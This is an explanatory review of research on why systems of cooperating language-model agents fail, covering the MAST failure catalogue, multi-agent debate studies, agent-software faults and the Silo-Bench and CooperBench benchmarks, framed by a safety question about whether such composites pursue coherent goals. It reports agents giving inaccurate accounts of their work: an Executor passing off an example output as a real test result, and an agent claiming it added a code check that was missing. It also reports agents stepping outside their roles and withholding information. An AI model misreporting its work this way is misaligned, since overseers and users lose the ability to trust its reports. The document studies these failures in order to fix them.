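# Why Systems of Cooperating Language-Model Agents Fail, and What the Failures Show About Their Coherence

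## What it means for a group of agents to be coherent

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. An *agent*, in the sense that became common in the 2020s, is a language model with instructions, a memory of its run so far, and tools for actions such as searching the web, running code or changing files. A *multi-agent system* consists of two or more agents that work on one task by exchanging messages or sharing files. Developers build these systems to write software, solve mathematical problems and carry out everyday tasks across several apps, usually hoping that a team of specialised agents will do better than one generalist. The results often disappoint because agents repeat steps, lose information in hand-offs, stop too early or drift from the task.

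Engineers study these failures to fix them, but the failures also bear on an older question in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. The question is whether a system whose parts each have their own instructions can steadily pursue one goal, as people fear a single powerful agent might. This means treating the whole system as a single agent, called a *composite*, and asking how coherent it is. "Coherent" has at least two meanings here, and a composite can be coherent in one sense but not in another.

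### Agents and the ways to connect them

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its prompt (its initial state), its conversation so far (its current state), and its ability to act on an environment. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop an agent runs in. The agent begins with a history *h* that contains only the task. At each step, the language model reads the history and picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the software appends both to *h*. When *h* grows longer than the model can take in at once, the software shortens it, so an instruction can disappear during a long run even though no agent rejected it. The *trace* is the full record of a run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results.

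An agent that checks its own work is still one agent under this definition, because everything passes through a single loop, but several agents can share one model. ChatDev, an open-source system that imitates a software company, has agents acting as chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester. In each of the runs that Cemri and colleagues collected, a single model played all of these roles. The roles differ in their instructions and in the information each has received, but any tendency of the underlying model is likely to appear in all of them.

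Kim and colleagues describe an agent system as having four components: a set of agents, the environment they share, a communication topology (who can send messages to whom) and an orchestration policy. The orchestration policy determines how outputs are combined, whether anyone can overrule an agent, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when the work stops. In many systems an *orchestrator*, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results.

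Suppose a customer asks a planner, a coder and a reviewer to write a game in which the player guesses a hidden five-letter word. The word must change each day and must not come from a fixed list. The table shows how the team would work under each of the four topologies that Kim and colleagues compared. The last column gives the overhead they measured, as a percentage of what a *single-agent baseline* needed. The baseline is one agent with the same task, tools and computing budget.

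| Topology | Who exchanges messages | The word-game team | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent reports to an aggregator, never to another agent | All three write a game; the aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them | 58% |
| Centralised | The orchestrator and each agent | The planner hands out coding and review, then merges the results over several rounds | 285% |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | All three debate the design in rounds until they agree | 263% |
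| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each agent, plus some direct links | The planner leads, but the reviewer can question the coder directly | 515% |

Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing who does what. In a centralised team, the orchestrator directs the work and the workers report to it. In a decentralised team, the agents both communicate and coordinate by debating. Some working systems don't fit the table neatly. MetaGPT, another imitation software company, runs as an assembly line. ChatDev runs as a series of phases, each broken into two-agent conversations in which one agent leads and the other assists.

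The topology affects where a mistake can enter and who could catch it. In the independent layout nobody compares the three games, so a fixed list in one of them goes straight to the customer. If a centralised team receives the request only in the planner's wording, neither the coder nor the reviewer sees a clause that the planner leaves out, and the reviewer checks the program against the same incomplete brief. A decentralised team that starts from the customer's own words has three chances to notice the clause, but its agents need to communicate a lot.

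### A word game with a list nobody wanted

The team delivers a game that runs and looks right, but it picks its daily word from a list inside the program. Something very close to this happened in ChatDev. Cemri and colleagues report that ChatDev, when asked for a standard game of this kind, produced a program with a fixed dictionary. When a second request asked for a new random word each day "without having a fixed word bank", ChatDev again produced a fixed list, along with new errors. Cemri and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in how the system is set up to interpret specifications. That is plausible, since the second request left little room for misunderstanding, but the delivered program alone cannot settle it, because at least three different sequences of events would produce the same file.

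The instruction may have been lost when the planner summarized the request as "daily five-letter guessing game", or when the software cut part of the history. The summary is the less likely cause in ChatDev, because every role's standing instructions include the customer's task. Even an instruction that is still in the prompt can have no effect by the time the coder writes the file.

Or an agent may not have kept to its role. The reviewer was supposed to compare the program with the request. If it only confirmed that the code compiled, or began rewriting the code itself, then no agent made the comparison, though every agent had the clause. Cemri and colleagues saw both kinds of failure in other cases. A product officer in ChatDev ended discussions without the chief executive's agreement, and reviewing agents checked only for compilation and leftover "to do" comments, although their prompts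 demanded thorough checks.

A less familiar possibility, which Cemri and colleagues do not propose, is that the instruction may have arrived and every agent may have performed its role, while the system as a whole consistently favours whatever ends the job soonest. A fixed list of words takes a few lines of code, whereas supplying a new word each day without a list requires an outside source, which the coder must find, connect and test. If so, the same team would take the same kind of short cut in a chess program or a tax calculator. A trace of a mathematics system built with the AG2 framework provides some evidence against so simple a preference, because one agent kept answering "continue" after the other had correctly explained that the problem lacked the information needed to solve it. That was a different system, so it does not rule out the preference in ChatDev.

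Experiments could distinguish the three accounts. If the list disappears when someone repeats the clause to the coder just before it writes the program, a lost instruction is the likely cause. If the list survives that but disappears when the reviewer has to check each clause by name, the review may be at fault. The preference for finishing is harder to identify, because a strict reviewer would block its effects too. Testing for it requires observing the team on many different jobs, including some where the quickest way to finish is something other than a list.

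### Task coherence and goal coherence

*Task coherence* is how well the actions of the parts fit together into one plan for the task at hand. *Goal coherence* is how far one goal can explain the composite's behaviour over time and across situations. A lost instruction and a neglected role are both lapses of task coherence, because in the first the coder works to a different request from the customer's, and in the second nobody carries out a review that the plan includes. We can't infer much from either lapse about what the composite would do in other circumstances. In the finishing case, the parts may fit together smoothly, but the plan they carry out is not the customer's. The composite's behaviour across many jobs would show a steady direction, so it has high goal coherence even though it delivers the wrong game.

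Conversely, a team can be coherent within each job but not across jobs. It might write exactly the program one customer orders on Monday, then on Tuesday write another customer a program that defeats it. The only goal connecting the two jobs is to do what the current customer asks.

Goal coherence is hard to judge after the fact, because some goal nearly always fits what a system did. Drexler, whose report is discussed below, similarly points out that a system meets the usual formal conditions for rational choice if it never acts, if it is indifferent to every outcome, or if it acts only once, since it then has no second choice that could contradict the first. One run of the word-game team therefore cannot show whether the composite has a goal. A proposed goal explains a system's behaviour only if it also predicts what the system does in situations that nobody used to guess the goal.

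Researchers also use a narrower notion, error-incoherence, which is the share of a system's error that comes from inconsistency between repeated runs rather than from a consistent mistake.

### Where the question comes from

In the 2010s, much writing on the risks of advanced AI pictured a single agent with one very broad goal. Such an agent would have reason to gather resources and protect itself, because both help with almost any broad goal. Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that developers could get the same abilities by building many AI services, each for a bounded task, including services that develop or coordinate other services. In Drexler's example, a translation service could benefit from deep knowledge of history or chemistry, but its task is only to turn one text into another, and the task ends when the translation is done.

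Drexler then argues that a collection of services need not amount to a single agent. He starts from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Even if every service meets these conditions, the collection may not, because "systems composed of rational agents need not maximize any utility function at all". There is no standard way to combine several agents' utilities into one. Game theory also shows that rational agents can end up with one outcome when another would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Services may compete for the same task or criticise each other's proposals, and developers can arrange this on purpose. A person can also consult one service and then its rival, which is not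 possible with a single agent.

Drexler's argument does not establish that an AI system with goals spread over many parts will be less coherent, and so less able to pursue anything dangerous for long, though it may encourage that hope. He writes about utility functions, not coherence in either sense above, and "need not" allows for collections that do behave as one agent. He acknowledges that services could be combined to build a unitary agent, and he counts the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour among the real concerns, since evolution produced powerful agents out of lesser ones.

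The safety in Drexler's proposal comes from the bounds on each task, from services that check one another, and from people who choose among them, not from parts that work badly together. Dropping sentences doesn't make a translation service safer. In the terms used here, his services would have high task coherence on each job and no goal that carries over from one job to the next. A team that cannot deliver a word game as specified falls short on task coherence, and people disagree about what, if anything, this shows about its goals.

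Since 2025, catalogues of failures have been available as evidence in this debate. One of them, MAST, lists 14 recurring ways that runs go wrong. Some people argue that failures are inherent in systems that divide work among agents, because agents will always lose part of what they know when they compress it into messages. Others think the systems are immature, and that the failures will pass as models improve and developers learn how to organise the agents. Still others respond that failure counts measure whether teams complete their tasks, not goal coherence.

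## What the catalogues of failures found

Cemri and colleagues derived the 14 failure modes in MAST from 150 traces of five systems, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours reading the traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines. They used grounded theory, a method from the social sciences. They started without hypotheses, gave every problem they noticed a descriptive label, compared the labels with each new case, and stopped when further traces showed no new kinds of failure.

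Labels are of little use if two people apply them differently. So three experts independently labelled the same five traces, discussed where they differed, and rewrote the definitions, adding, merging or dropping modes as they went. They did this three times, on 15 traces in all, and by the final rounds their average agreement had reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of judgements on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two annotators who nearly always answered "absent" would agree most of the time without reading the traces.

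Labelling all the traces by hand would have cost too much, so Cemri and colleagues gave a language model, OpenAI's o1, the definitions and a few human-labelled examples and had it do the labelling. On traces held out from the joint labelling, its judgements matched the experts' 94% of the time, and the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would produce a match about 74% of the time. The model missed 23% of the labels the experts had assigned, and 17% of the labels it assigned were not among the experts'. Cemri and colleagues then used it to label 1,642 traces from seven systems.

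The 0.88 measures agreement among three people who had spent about ten hours discussing their disagreements, so people given only the definitions would probably agree less. The 0.79 that annotators reached on OpenManus and Magentic-One is a better guide, because those two systems were not used to write the definitions. All of these figures come from the team that wrote the list.

### The modes and their shares

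Cemri and colleagues sort the modes into three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. The last column of the table, which is not part of MAST, shows whether a single agent could fail in each way, judging by the mode's definition.

| Failure mode | What happens | Share | Could a lone agent do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System design** | | **44.2%** | |
| Disobeying the task specification | The work breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% | Yes |
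| Disobeying the role | An agent steps outside its job, perhaps into another agent's | 1.5% | No |
| Step repetition | An agent redoes a finished step for no reason | 15.7% | Yes |
| Losing the conversation history | Recent messages drop out and the agent falls back to an earlier state | 2.8% | Yes |
| Missed termination | The agents do not notice that they should stop | 12.4% | With a user |
| **Misalignment between agents** | | **32.4%** | |
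| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without cause | 2.2% | With a user |
| Not asking for clarification | An agent goes ahead on unclear or missing data | 6.8% | With a user |
| Task derailment | An agent works on something other than the task | 7.4% | Yes |
| Withholding information | An agent does not pass on something others need | 0.85% | No |
| Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards a colleague's advice or findings | 1.9% | No |
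| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons towards one action and takes another | 13.2% | Yes |
| **Verification** | | **23.5%** | |
| Premature termination | The work ends before the agents have met the objective | 6.2% | With a user |
| No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% | Yes |
| Incorrect verification | Somebody checks, and the check is wrong | 9.1% | Yes |

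The shares add up to about 100%, so they are shares of the labelled failures, not of runs. One run can receive several labels, and AG2 averaged between 2.2 and 3.1 labels per run on three sets of test questions. Step repetition made up 15.7% of the labelled failures, but the share of runs that repeat a step can be much higher. When ChatDev ran on Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, it repeated steps in 96 runs out of 100.

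Step repetition, reasoning-action mismatch and missed termination together make up 41% of the labels. Derailment is less common. In one AG2 run, an agent had to work out how much John spent on goats and cows at the market. It correctly calculated $4,500, but went on to calculate how much he had left and gave $5,500 as its answer. Another AG2 agent had eight quiz scores and a forgotten ninth, but it divided as though there were ten and reported a score of 130, which nobody checked.

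Failures that people might expect from badly organised teams are rare. Disobeying a role accounts for 1.5% of the labels, losing the conversation history for 2.8%, and withholding information for less than 1%.

### Which failures need a second agent

Only three modes strictly need a second agent: disobeying a role, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Together they make up 4.25% of the labels. (A lone agent may also have a role, but straying from it is hard to tell apart from disobeying the task.) Four more modes involve a dialogue partner, who could be a human user. For instance, a lone agent can fail to ask its user a question, or carry on after the user has what they wanted. Including these four brings the total to about 32%. The remaining seven modes, with 68% of the labels, can occur in an agent working alone.

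Dividing the work may cause more than 4% of the failures, because each mode describes what a reader can see in a trace, which may not be the cause. In a run on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, a supervisor agent had to log in to a phone service. The agent in charge of the phone knew the required username format but did not mention it, and the supervisor kept trying to log in without asking. Cemri and colleagues label the episode as withholding information, which needs two agents. An annotator could as reasonably record a failure to ask for clarification or a string of repeated steps, and the episode would then fall outside the strict count. Cemri and colleagues warn that missing information can result from withholding, ignored input or a badly managed history, and that automated annotators may confuse modes with similar symptoms.

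Labelling errors matter most for the modes with small shares. If o1's false labels were spread evenly over the 14 modes, each mode would receive about 1.2% of all labels by mistake, which is more than the total share for withholding information. The three strictly multi-agent modes are probably uncommon as visible events, but their combined 4% share could be off by half in either direction.

The sorting also cannot show how often a single agent would fail in these ways, because Cemri and colleagues did not label single-agent runs of the same tasks. A single agent can repeat a step, but it can see its own history and may do so less often than an agent that has to learn from messages what other agents have finished. Without that comparison, the 68% could reflect mistakes the underlying models make in any setting or mistakes caused by working in a team.

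### How much the MAST figures can bear

The category names in MAST imply causes. Disobeying the task specification is classed as a "system design" failure, yet Cemri and colleagues list three possible causes: a flawed workflow, a poor prompt from the user, or the limits of the language model. They favour the first partly because changing ChatDev's prompts and workflow improved its results with the same model. They also say they concentrated on failures that better design could plausibly reduce, while acknowledging that some failures, such as inventing facts, come from basic limits of the models. That focus is sensible for people who want to repair systems, but it means MAST can't be used to work out what proportion of failures the models are responsible for, because it was not meant to cover all of those.

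The overall share of each type of failure depends on which runs went into the pool. AG2 supplied 597 of the 1,642 traces, ChatDev and MetaGPT together supplied another 760, and HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus supplied 30 each. The systems fail in different ways, so a pool with more AppWorld runs would produce a different ranking. AppWorld's agents often stopped too early, OpenManus tended to repeat steps, and HyperAgent combined repeated steps with faulty checks. Weak models also affect the shares more than their number of runs suggests, since runs on CodeLlama, a small model with 7 billion parameters, drew almost seven labels each, against about two and a half for Qwen.

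*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on the limits of AI agents, only two of them mainly about multi-agent coordination. It gives MAST's category shares as roughly 42, 37 and 21%, while the shares in the 1,642 traces are 44, 32 and 24%. The review's figures apparently come from an earlier and smaller collection. The order of the categories is the same in both, but differences of a few points between categories mean little.

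Cemri and colleagues also compared successful and unsuccessful runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT to see which modes go with failure. They concluded that some modes are nearly always fatal, because missed termination and withheld information appeared only in failed runs. Their percentages fit groups of 10 successes and 20 failures for ChatDev, and 12 and 18 for MetaGPT. If those were the group sizes, withheld information occurred in one failed run of each system, which is too little evidence to call it fatal. Disobeying the task specification was twice as common in MetaGPT's successes as in its failures, which makes sense only if the difference is noise or the label covers trivial lapses. The comparison better supports the finding that failure modes also occur in successful runs.

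The most quoted figure is that the systems fail between 41% and 86.7% of the time, but they did not all take the same test. ChatDev, MetaGPT and OpenManus wrote small programs such as tic-tac-toe, HyperAgent repaired faults in real software projects, and Magentic-One answered questions that require web searches and files. Cemri and colleagues say that the rates are not directly comparable. The range shows that the systems were unreliable on these tests, but not which of them is better organised. Nearly two-thirds of the traces came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since superseded, so the rates describe the technology in early 2025.

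### Debates that end in the wrong answer

The 14 MAST modes don't include premature consensus, in which agents agree on an answer before they have checked it. Most of the MAST systems divide the labour, so their agents seldom answer the same question and compare results, as agents in a debate do. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates of three, five or seven agents on finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge and programming. In the first round of a typical debate, each agent answers alone and states how confident it is. In later rounds, it sees the others' answers, confidence and explanations, and may revise its own. The debate ends when all agree. If they still disagree after five rounds, a moderator picks an answer. In some runs, a supervisor asks questions and gives guidance during the debate.

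Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 tasks, of which 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and analysed the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round. Their catalogue relied less on human readers than MAST did. The team fixed six broad categories in advance, then had a small language model summarise each failed debate and propose labels. Other models and a clustering program merged these labels into a hierarchy. To check the result, three annotators each read 200 failed debates and described what had gone wrong before seeing the categories. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of the detailed labels. The automatic labels also matched the annotators' agreed labels fairly closely, scoring 0.84 at the detailed level, where 1 is a perfect match.

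*Recovery* failures, in which a group fails to correct an error or keep a better answer when it has the chance, appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. *Consensus* failures, in which a group settles on an answer in a flawed way, appeared in 83.4%. Reasoning mistakes appeared in only 43%. Poor information sharing, the closest match to MAST's withholding, occurred in 29 of 3,211 debates.

The high figure for recovery failures is less informative than it looks, because choosing failed debates of more than one round nearly guarantees that label. A standard debate goes beyond one round only if the agents did not all agree at first. If they then finish with a wrong answer, they had a chance to correct themselves and did not use it well, which is close to the definition of a recovery failure.

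Pitre and colleagues made a more useful comparison by also examining successful debates. They sampled 500 debates that had lasted several rounds and ended in the right answer, and asked a model to list any errors without telling it the outcome. It found at least one error in 91.2% of the debates, and 2.4 on average. The table compares these debates with 2,277 failed ones from the same six datasets, none of which covers programming.

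| Type of error | Failed debates | Successful debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 94% | 37% |
| *Persistent wrong framing* | 60% | 8% |
| Consensus | 93% | 51% |
| *Premature consensus* | 71% | 20% |
| Coordination, including a poor moderator | 53% | 14% |
| Use of tools and evidence | 38% | 39% |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Communication | 18% | 35% |

Persistent wrong framing means that agents stick to a mistaken reading of the problem after someone has offered a correction or an alternative. It shows the largest relative difference, occurring 7.5 times as often in failed debates as in successful ones. Errors of reasoning and of evidence are equally common in both. Pitre and colleagues conclude that groups differ more in whether they recover from mistakes than in whether they make them.

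These gaps may be smaller than they appear. Failed debates were labelled by a procedure that assumed a failure and looked for its causes, while successful debates were labelled without knowledge of the result. This difference probably explains the reversed figures for communication, and Pitre and colleagues advise readers to interpret only the large gaps. But another part of their work casts doubt on the large gap in premature consensus. To train a program that gives early warning of errors, they assembled 152 pairs of debates, each pair on a single question, with one debate that ended right and one that ended wrong. A model that did not know the outcomes found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between right and wrong endings. Failed recovery after disagreement was also split almost evenly, under a definition that the team had rewritten to remove any mention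 of the correct answer.

This casts serious doubt on the gap between 71% and 20%. Most of it disappears when the failed and successful debates address the same question and the same blind annotator labels both. Hard questions may produce both hasty agreement and wrong answers, or the annotators may have seen haste in the failed debates because they knew those debates had failed. The matched pairs did not cover persistent wrong framing, so the gap for that failure may be more reliable. But a group that keeps a wrong framing to the end will usually give a wrong answer, so the label partly restates the outcome.

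Changes in the agents' answers are firmer evidence, because they can be counted without interpreting a transcript. Across the six datasets, 61% of debates began with a wrong majority, and about a third of those ended with the right answer. When the first majority was right, the group ended with a wrong answer in roughly one debate in eleven. An agent that was right while the majority was wrong changed the outcome in 5.8% of debates, and the others overrode it in 13.5%. On ethical judgements they overrode it in 29%. The agents' confidence also rose from the first round to the last, by about 10 points out of 100 when they were wrong and about 5 when they were right.

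So these groups mostly keep the position they start from. In the terms of the previous section, their task coherence is poor, because the information that would have solved the problem is sometimes in the group but does not reach the final answer. But a group locked into a wrong framing is still orderly. Its members agree, reinforce one another and stay on the same course for several rounds. MAST's missed terminations and repeated steps look quite different, and a single failure rate that combines both kinds of failure hides the difference.

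The study's agents ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, so it provides no direct evidence about the strongest commercial systems of 2026. Pitre and colleagues also note that their corpus does not capture long projects in which agents work mainly through files, tools and shared memory. Gradual drift from a goal would have time to develop in such projects. The study also compares team sizes, roles and access to evidence, and these comparisons bear on whether better organisation helps.

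### Faults in the software around the agents

Both catalogues start from runs in which a language model did something odd, but multi-agent systems also have ordinary software bugs. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied these bugs in 40 widely used open-source projects for building or running agents. They gathered 13,602 resolved bug reports and accepted code fixes, and analysed a random sample of 385, stratified to preserve the proportions of frameworks, libraries, tools and applications. Two of the researchers read all 385 in batches of 25 and, as in MAST, derived the categories from the cases. The study identified 34 fault types in four groups.

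The largest group contains 155 faults in installation, software dependencies, error handling, interfaces and documentation, which have little to do with intelligence. Another 86 faults concern the model and the loop that controls the agent, 67 concern memory and the interpretation of inputs, and 62 concern tools and external services. Only six of the faults concern coordination between processes that run at the same time. The most common root cause, at 28%, is a mismatch between the data format one component produces and the format another expects, as when a model returns loosely structured text to a program that accepts only a strict format.

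Some of these bugs would produce the symptoms in MAST. In AutoGen, the framework from which AG2 descends, faulty termination logic left agents running after they should have stopped. In Langflow, a tool for building agent workflows, a wrong setting made the whole sequence run several times and call the same tools again. Someone who read only the traces might record a missed termination in the first case and step repetition in the second, and blame the agents. MAST's annotators worked from traces and did not examine the programs' code, so it is unknown how many of its labels result from bugs like these.

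The two kinds of evidence miss opposite kinds of failure. People file a bug report when something crashes or misbehaves in a way that a programmer can fix. A team of agents that agrees on a wrong answer triggers no error message, so the six coordination faults are almost no evidence of how often coordination fails. Shah and colleagues do record 24 cases of anomalous behaviour by agents (7% of the symptoms they identified), such as repeated reasoning steps, broken roles, lost context and breakdowns between collaborators.

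They also surveyed 145 developers, most of them from industry, and asked how relevant each of the 34 fault types was in practice. The average rating was 3.97 out of 5, and 83.8% of respondents said the list covered the faults they had encountered. Some named missing faults, including coordination problems between agents and semantic failures, where the program runs without an error but gives a wrong result. Shah and colleagues recruited partly among the main contributors to the same 40 projects, so the faults were likely to look familiar. The gaps that respondents named are more informative, because the other two catalogues describe those same failures. The survey covers agentic software in general, and about half of the respondents had less than a year's experience with it, so it cannot show how common those gaps are in multi-agent work.

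### Finding the agent responsible

To tell whether a failure comes from one weak agent or from how the whole system is arranged, a reader needs to know which agent went wrong and when, as well as the label given to the run. This can be hard to determine, as in a run where HyperAgent was trying to fix a bug in matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs. Its Navigator, which searches the code, thought of a possible fix but did not send it to the Planner, which directs the work. Later the Executor, which runs tests, wrote that its output was "just an example", but the Planner treated it as a real result and thanked the Executor for running the test. Cemri and colleagues label the run as role disobedience and withheld information. Both labels point to the Navigator, although the made-up test result seems at least as damaging.

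A natural way to assign responsibility for a failure is to ask whether the run would have succeeded if one agent had acted differently at one step. Researchers have built several collections of failures to train and test programs that answer such questions, and Pitre and colleagues survey them. In a 2025 collection, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues identified the responsible agent and the decisive step in failures from 127 systems, with 184 annotations in all. Also in 2025, Fanqi Kong and colleagues produced 9,533 traces by deliberately inserting errors, so they knew which agent was at fault. However, inserted errors may not resemble the ones that agents make by themselves, and they give each failure a single origin, which a natural failure may not have.

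Pitre and colleagues summarise this work by saying that the responsible agent or the decisive step can remain hard to locate even after the failure is known. Their own tests support caution about automatic diagnosis in general. When they asked off-the-shelf language models to read whole debates and label the errors, the models sometimes recognised the broad categories but did badly on detailed ones, especially those that require tracing a mistake to a particular turn and judging whether a later message repaired it. Identifying the responsible agent requires the same tracing and judgement.

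A failure may have no single culprit. In 2026, Yeonjun In and colleagues assembled 289 traces from 121 configurations of agents, and they argue against diagnosing each failure by one root cause. In the matplotlib run, either a more honest Executor or a more attentive Planner might have been enough to save the repair. In the phone example, either agent could have prevented the failed logins by sending one message. An annotator who has to name one agent in such a case must choose between two sufficient fixes, and the choice will then appear in the data as a fact about that agent.

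## The case that the failures are built into divided systems

Some researchers trace failures like the one in the matplotlib run to the division of work itself. On this view, better models may reduce such failures but will not end them.

### Capable members in a faulty organisation

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models alone will not remove all the failures in MAST. They draw on the study of human organisations, where capable people can fail disastrously together if the structure around them is flawed. They cite Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about high-risk technologies such as nuclear power. Perrow argued that when the parts of a system interact in ways nobody can foresee, and trouble spreads quickly between them, occasional serious accidents are unavoidable however good the operators are.

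Cemri and colleagues also cite work by Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin on high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with very few accidents, and take it to show that sound design can prevent such failures. Perrow, by contrast, concluded that some accidents remain after every redesign. Cemri and colleagues mostly side with the high-reliability research, since they argue for better design, though they accept that better models may be needed too. They conjecture that the failures come from the structure of today's systems, but this does not imply that every way of dividing work must fail.

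They also suggest that some failures occur because agents do not model what other agents need to know. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. The phone agent's silence about the username format is an example of such a failure. Standard message formats are unlikely to fix this, because such errors occur even when agents in one framework write to each other in plain language. But Cemri and colleagues say that targeted training could improve theory of mind, in which case better models could reduce this part of the problem.

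Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) go further in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, attributing 79% of the failures in MAST to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the models. That figure matches the combined share of the first two MAST categories in the early version of the data. Many failures in those categories can occur with a single agent, so the 79% is a poor measure of how many failures result from dividing work among agents.

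Their account of how messages go wrong is more useful. Agents exchange unstructured text, so the meaning of an instruction can shift over several exchanges even though no single message is plainly wrong. In the word game, "without a fixed word bank" might become "vary the words", and then "pick a word at random from the list", which contradicts the customer's request.

Some evidence also suggests that a more capable model can make a badly arranged team worse. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, a blog post by Meiklejohn (2026), summarises MAS-FIRE, a study that inserted faults into running teams. When the researchers told one agent to accept another's instructions unconditionally, teams using GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness, while teams using the weaker DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes the gap to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly, including bad ones.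 No sensible designer would give that order, but the result fits the organisational argument because the harm came from who had authority over whom.

### What a message cannot carry

The argument from information theory is more precise. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set it out as follows. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent could see, and *M* a message that some agent writes on the basis of *C*. The writer has no access to *Y* except through *C*. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, then gives

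I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Rewriting or summarising *C* can lose information about the answer but cannot add any.

Tran and Kiela then derive that the lowest error rate achievable from the full context *C* is never higher than the lowest achievable from the message. Suppose the best possible reader of the message is wrong 20% of the time. An agent that holds *C* could write itself the same message, ignore everything else, and answer as that reader would, so it would also be wrong 20% of the time. If the rest of *C* is useful, the agent can do better.

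Losses can build up along a chain of agents. Suppose each agent sees only the message from the agent before, and a fact, such as the customer's ban on a fixed word list, survives each hand-off with probability 0.95. The fact then survives *n* hand-offs with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.77 for five hand-offs and 0.60 for ten. If the job depends on three such facts and they are lost independently, all three survive five hand-offs only 46% of the time. For one fact to have a 95% chance of surviving ten hand-offs, each hand-off would have to preserve it 99.5% of the time. The 0.95 is only an illustration, and Kim and colleagues, who measured how errors grow in real teams, found that the growth depends on the topology.

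### Scattered information: Silo-Bench

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can compute an answer when each holds only part of the data. Its 30 tasks have three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others. Medium tasks, such as computing running totals, mainly require neighbouring agents to exchange results. In the hardest, such as sorting a list, any agent may need data from any other. Teams had 2 to 100 agents, each holding an equal share of the data, and communicated by direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. A run counted as a full success only if every agent submitted the correct answer.

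The experiment covered three open-weight models and 1,620 runs. The average success rate was 37% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 17% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8% for Qwen3-Next-80B. DeepSeek's rate was 62% on the easiest tasks and 12% on the hardest. It also fell from 61% in pairs to 18% in teams of 100, and DeepSeek never succeeded on the hardest tasks with 50 or more agents.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues gave all the data to a single agent running on GPT-OSS-120B. With the amount of data that two agents would share, it solved 80% of the hardest tasks, while the pair solved 41%. The exact gap is uncertain because their figures are inconsistent. The pair's success rate averages 62% over the three grades of difficulty in this comparison, but GPT-OSS pairs have a rate of 34% in another set of results, which would make the gap larger.

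The logs show where runs went wrong. Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs, half of them successful. In 112 runs an agent submitted its answer too early; one did so after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. In 90 the agents submitted different answers, and in 86 an agent had received all the data and still computed the wrong result, such as 619 instead of 620. (One run can fall into several of these groups.)

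The data-processing inequality cannot explain those 86 runs, because the agents had received the information. It also doesn't explain the early submissions, since the agents could have waited. Silo-Bench shows that these models are bad at judging when they have enough information and at combining what they receive, though a later model might do both well. The agents did organise themselves sensibly without being told how. For the largest-number task, nearly all messages went to one agent, which is the most efficient pattern.

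### Shared work: CooperBench

*Silo-Bench* divides data, while *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a programming job. The researchers wrote sets of new features for 12 open-source software libraries, making 652 tasks in which two agents each add one feature to the same code. Each agent sees only its own feature's description and works on its own copy of the code, but can message the other at any time. A program then merges the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. The researchers confirmed that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution, but in 77% of the tasks the separate reference solutions conflict when merged unchanged.

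Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent assigned both features. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some of that drop may occur because more features have to work. If each added agent brought another feature, and each feature worked independently with the probability implied by the two-agent result, success would fall to 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The observed rates are lower, and coordination problems could explain the difference.

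Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without letting the agents communicate, and the success rate did not differ significantly. Messages reduced merge conflicts, which occurred in 29% of runs whose first message contained a plan and in 51% of the others. But the agents mostly agreed on who would edit which lines and neglected what the code should do. In one case study they divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values that their two pieces of code needed to share.

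The researchers read fifty failed runs closely and found similar lapses. In 42% of them, an agent clearly explained its plan and its partner proceeded as if it had not been told. In another 32%, an agent broke a promise. One agent said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code.

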